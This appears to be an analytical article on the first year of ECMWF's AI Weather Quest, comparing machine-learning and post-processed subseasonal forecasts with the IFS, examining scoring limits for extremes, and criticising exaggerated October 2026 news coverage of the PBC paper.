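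*The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) covers the first two seasons, from September 2025 to February 2026, and groups the entries by how they use numerical forecasts. Data-driven systems use no numerical forecast as input, post-processing systems correct one, and hybrids combine numerical forecasts with past observations. The 42 teams entered 74 models, and about half of the models that forecast every variable for a full season were data-driven.

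| Best system of its type | Type | Significantly better than the IFS on |
|---|---|---|
| MicroDuet | post-processing | temperature, pressure and rain, at both lead times |
| AIFShera, from ECMWF | data-driven | mainly rain, at both lead times |
| A model from the Fengshun family | hybrid | mainly rain, at both lead times |

MicroDuet, the entry by Guan and colleagues, was the only submission to beat the IFS significantly on everything. It starts from the IFS's forecasts, so its success is evidence for correcting a numerical model rather than replacing it. The team had to prepare its forecasts at weekends because the ECMWF data it relied on arrived late, according to ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026).

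ECMWF picked the best system of each type after seeing the scores, which tends to overstate the winner's skill, especially among the many data-driven entries. Even with that advantage, AIFShera showed little significant improvement on temperature or pressure. The significance test compares the models' weekly results over 26 weeks and treats the weeks as independent, although slow influences such as La Niña can help the same model for months.

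#### Why rain was easier to improve

In the autumn season, the debiased rain forecasts of all six weather centres in the comparison did worse than climatology. MicroDuet scored 0.06 to 0.07, about twice the score of the centres' combined forecast for days 19 to 25 and three times its score for days 26 to 32.

One of the best winter entries needed hardly any machine learning. Lu Peng of the Jiangsu Climate Center in China entered a model called LPM, which combines two versions of ECMWF's forecast. One is debiased with reforecasts in the usual way. The other is compared with past weather in ERA5, after subtracting the model's average error over the past few weeks for temperature and pressure. For rain, Lu left the second version uncorrected. LPM came second at days 19 to 25 and third at days 26 to 32. ECMWF's *DJF Awards Webinar* includes Lu's scores:

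| Variable | IFS, days 19–25 | LPM, days 19–25 | IFS, days 26–32 | LPM, days 26–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.062 | 0.089 | 0.036 | 0.057 |
| Pressure | 0.056 | 0.047 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Rain | 0.013 | 0.065 | −0.005 | 0.046 |

Lu describes the method as simple and requiring no training, yet it improved rain forecasts far more than temperature forecasts. The uncorrected version alone was also much better for rain than the debiased one. This agrees with Guan and colleagues' finding that debiasing removes most of the small skill in ECMWF's rain forecasts. The IFS benchmark is therefore easy to beat on rain, which may explain some of the AI models' advantage. The uncorrected IFS or LPM would be a harder benchmark.

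ECMWF's later results for its own AI model are also more modest. When ECMWF announced AIFS-SUBS in December 2026, it described the model's real-time rain forecasts about four weeks ahead, issued since July 2025, as close to those of the IFS.

#### The later seasons

ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* page names CMAandFDU, SBUHybrid and IgnisNeuralis42 as top scorers for March to May 2026, but gives no scores. MicroEnsemble, the team behind MicroDuet, is not on the list. That does not prove that other teams overtook it, because the lists are not strict rankings. The winter list, for example, included ECMWF's AIFS team as the best purely data-driven entrant.

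CMAandFDU, a team from the China Meteorological Administration and Fudan University, includes developers of FuXi-S2S. It has entered both data-driven and hybrid models, so its place on the spring list does not show that a stand-alone AI model did best. ECMWF's *Register for the AI Weather Quest* (2026) announced presentations from CMAandFDU, MicroEnsemble and the European team CLINT for the 24 September awards event, which covered the whole first year.

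The number of models that beat climatology grew during the year. In March, Talib and colleagues suggested that teams were improving their systems, but in August ECMWF found that most of the growth came from new models. The number of skilful models among those that had taken part in at least 80% of the weeks stayed fairly stable. Progress is also hard to measure because teams can change a model between seasons, and ECMWF's advisory board noted that ECMWF's *AI WQ Advisory Board mtg 7 Summary of results* (2026) could not easily link such changes to performance.

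ECMWF also noticed particularly high skill during the 2026 El Niño and that year's heat waves outside the tropics. But a forecast that favours warm conditions throughout a hot summer can score well without identifying the hottest weeks. From week three onwards, ECMWF's own forecasts for France mostly failed to identify them.

#### Why the Quest does not settle the question for extremes

Forecasts in fifths do not show how likely a team thinks an extreme week is. Suppose two teams both give a 40% chance of the hottest fifth. One may think there is a 10% chance of a week in the hottest 5%, and the other a 25% chance. Their entries are identical, so nobody can score the difference later.

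A season is also too short to test forecasts of rare events. At any one place, 13 independent weeks have about an even chance of including none in the hottest 5%, and a full year includes only two or three on average. Scoring the whole globe adds cases, but they are not all independent, because one heat wave or cold outbreak can affect thousands of grid cells at once. ECMWF considers a single year too short to fully assess even the average skill of AIFS-SUBS, and rare events need a longer test.

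ECMWF looked separately at three cold weeks in January 2026, in Europe, across Eurasia and in North America. AIFShera scored relatively well in all three. The weeks were chosen because they were cold, which favours any model with a cold bias. But AIFShera also scored well over the northern middle and high latitudes for the whole winter, so a general cold bias probably doesn't explain those results. Three weeks scored in fifths are too few to show that it gives better warnings of severe cold than the IFS.

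For the second year, ECMWF (2026) is adding regional scores and forecasts of the MJO and tropical storms. It will also publish submitted forecasts as soon as each week's deadline passes, making it easier to count how many strong warnings come true. The core forecasts of temperature and rain keep the same three- and four-week lead times, and ECMWF has announced no separate category for the hottest or wettest 5%.

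#### Who runs the competition and who enters it

ECMWF organises the Quest, enters its own AI models and supplies the main numerical benchmark. Joshua Talib, who works on the evaluation, and Jakob Schloer, who presented the AIFS entries, are also co-authors of the PBC paper. Soukayna Mouatadid, one of the paper's two lead authors, was on the Quest's advisory board in August 2026. The paper declares no competing interests but notes that five of its authors work for Microsoft.

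These links leave little room to change the scores, because every team follows the same rules and ECMWF publishes the forecasts and the scoring code, so other researchers can check the rankings. The links matter more for judgements such as which cases to highlight, how to classify the models and how to describe the results. An analysis by researchers with no entry in the competition would help with those judgements.

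### The headlines of October 2026

The PBC paper appeared in *Nature* in October 2026, and news reports made much larger claims than its scores support. Paul (2026) wrote in Popular Science, in *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast*, that the method challenges 50 years of chaos theory. Gizmodo promised better warnings of extreme weather up to six weeks ahead, in a headline that MIT News reproduced as *Forget the 10-Day Forecast*. In November, the Boston Globe called the method a "tremendous breakthrough", quoted in MIT News' *Predicting the weather weeks in advance has always been a challenge*.

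The paper's tests end at day 32, about four and a half weeks ahead, so they provide no evidence about weeks five and six.

The forecast is also not reliable in the everyday sense of usually being right. PBC raised the RPSS of debiased temperature forecasts by about a third, for example from 0.09 to 0.12. Suppose temperatures follow a bell curve and the score is the same everywhere. On a date when the warm signal is stronger than on five out of six dates, the chance of a week in the hottest fifth, normally 20%, would be about 31% before the correction and 33% after it. For the hottest 5%, a warning of the strength calculated earlier would still be a false alarm about three times out of four.

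In MIT's announcement, *Researchers improve weather forecasts looking two to six weeks out*, Winn (2026) went further than the paper by writing that PBC "doubled forecasting accuracy" when applied to a gold-standard model. In the paper, the doubling refers to the average skill score of AIFS-SUBS, which started at 0.03. For debiased ECMWF forecasts, the average skill score over the three variables rose from roughly 0.06 to 0.10, and more than half of that gain came from rain. That rise reduces the average error, as measured by the RPS, by only about 4%, although it is large as a percentage of the skill score.

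ECMWF's debiased temperature and pressure forecasts already beat climatology two to six weeks ahead in the same tests, although Winn also reported that PBC's forecasts were the first to do so. PBC increases the margin for those variables and adds positive scores for rain.

The results do not contradict chaos theory either, since the theory's two-week limit applies to a particular day's weather, not to the odds for a weekly average. Local television coverage was mixed. CBS Boston asked in a video whether an accurate six-week forecast had arrived, while CBS News, in the headline of *MIT researchers use AI to improve weather forecasts* (2026), claimed only an improvement, though still "up to 6 weeks in advance".
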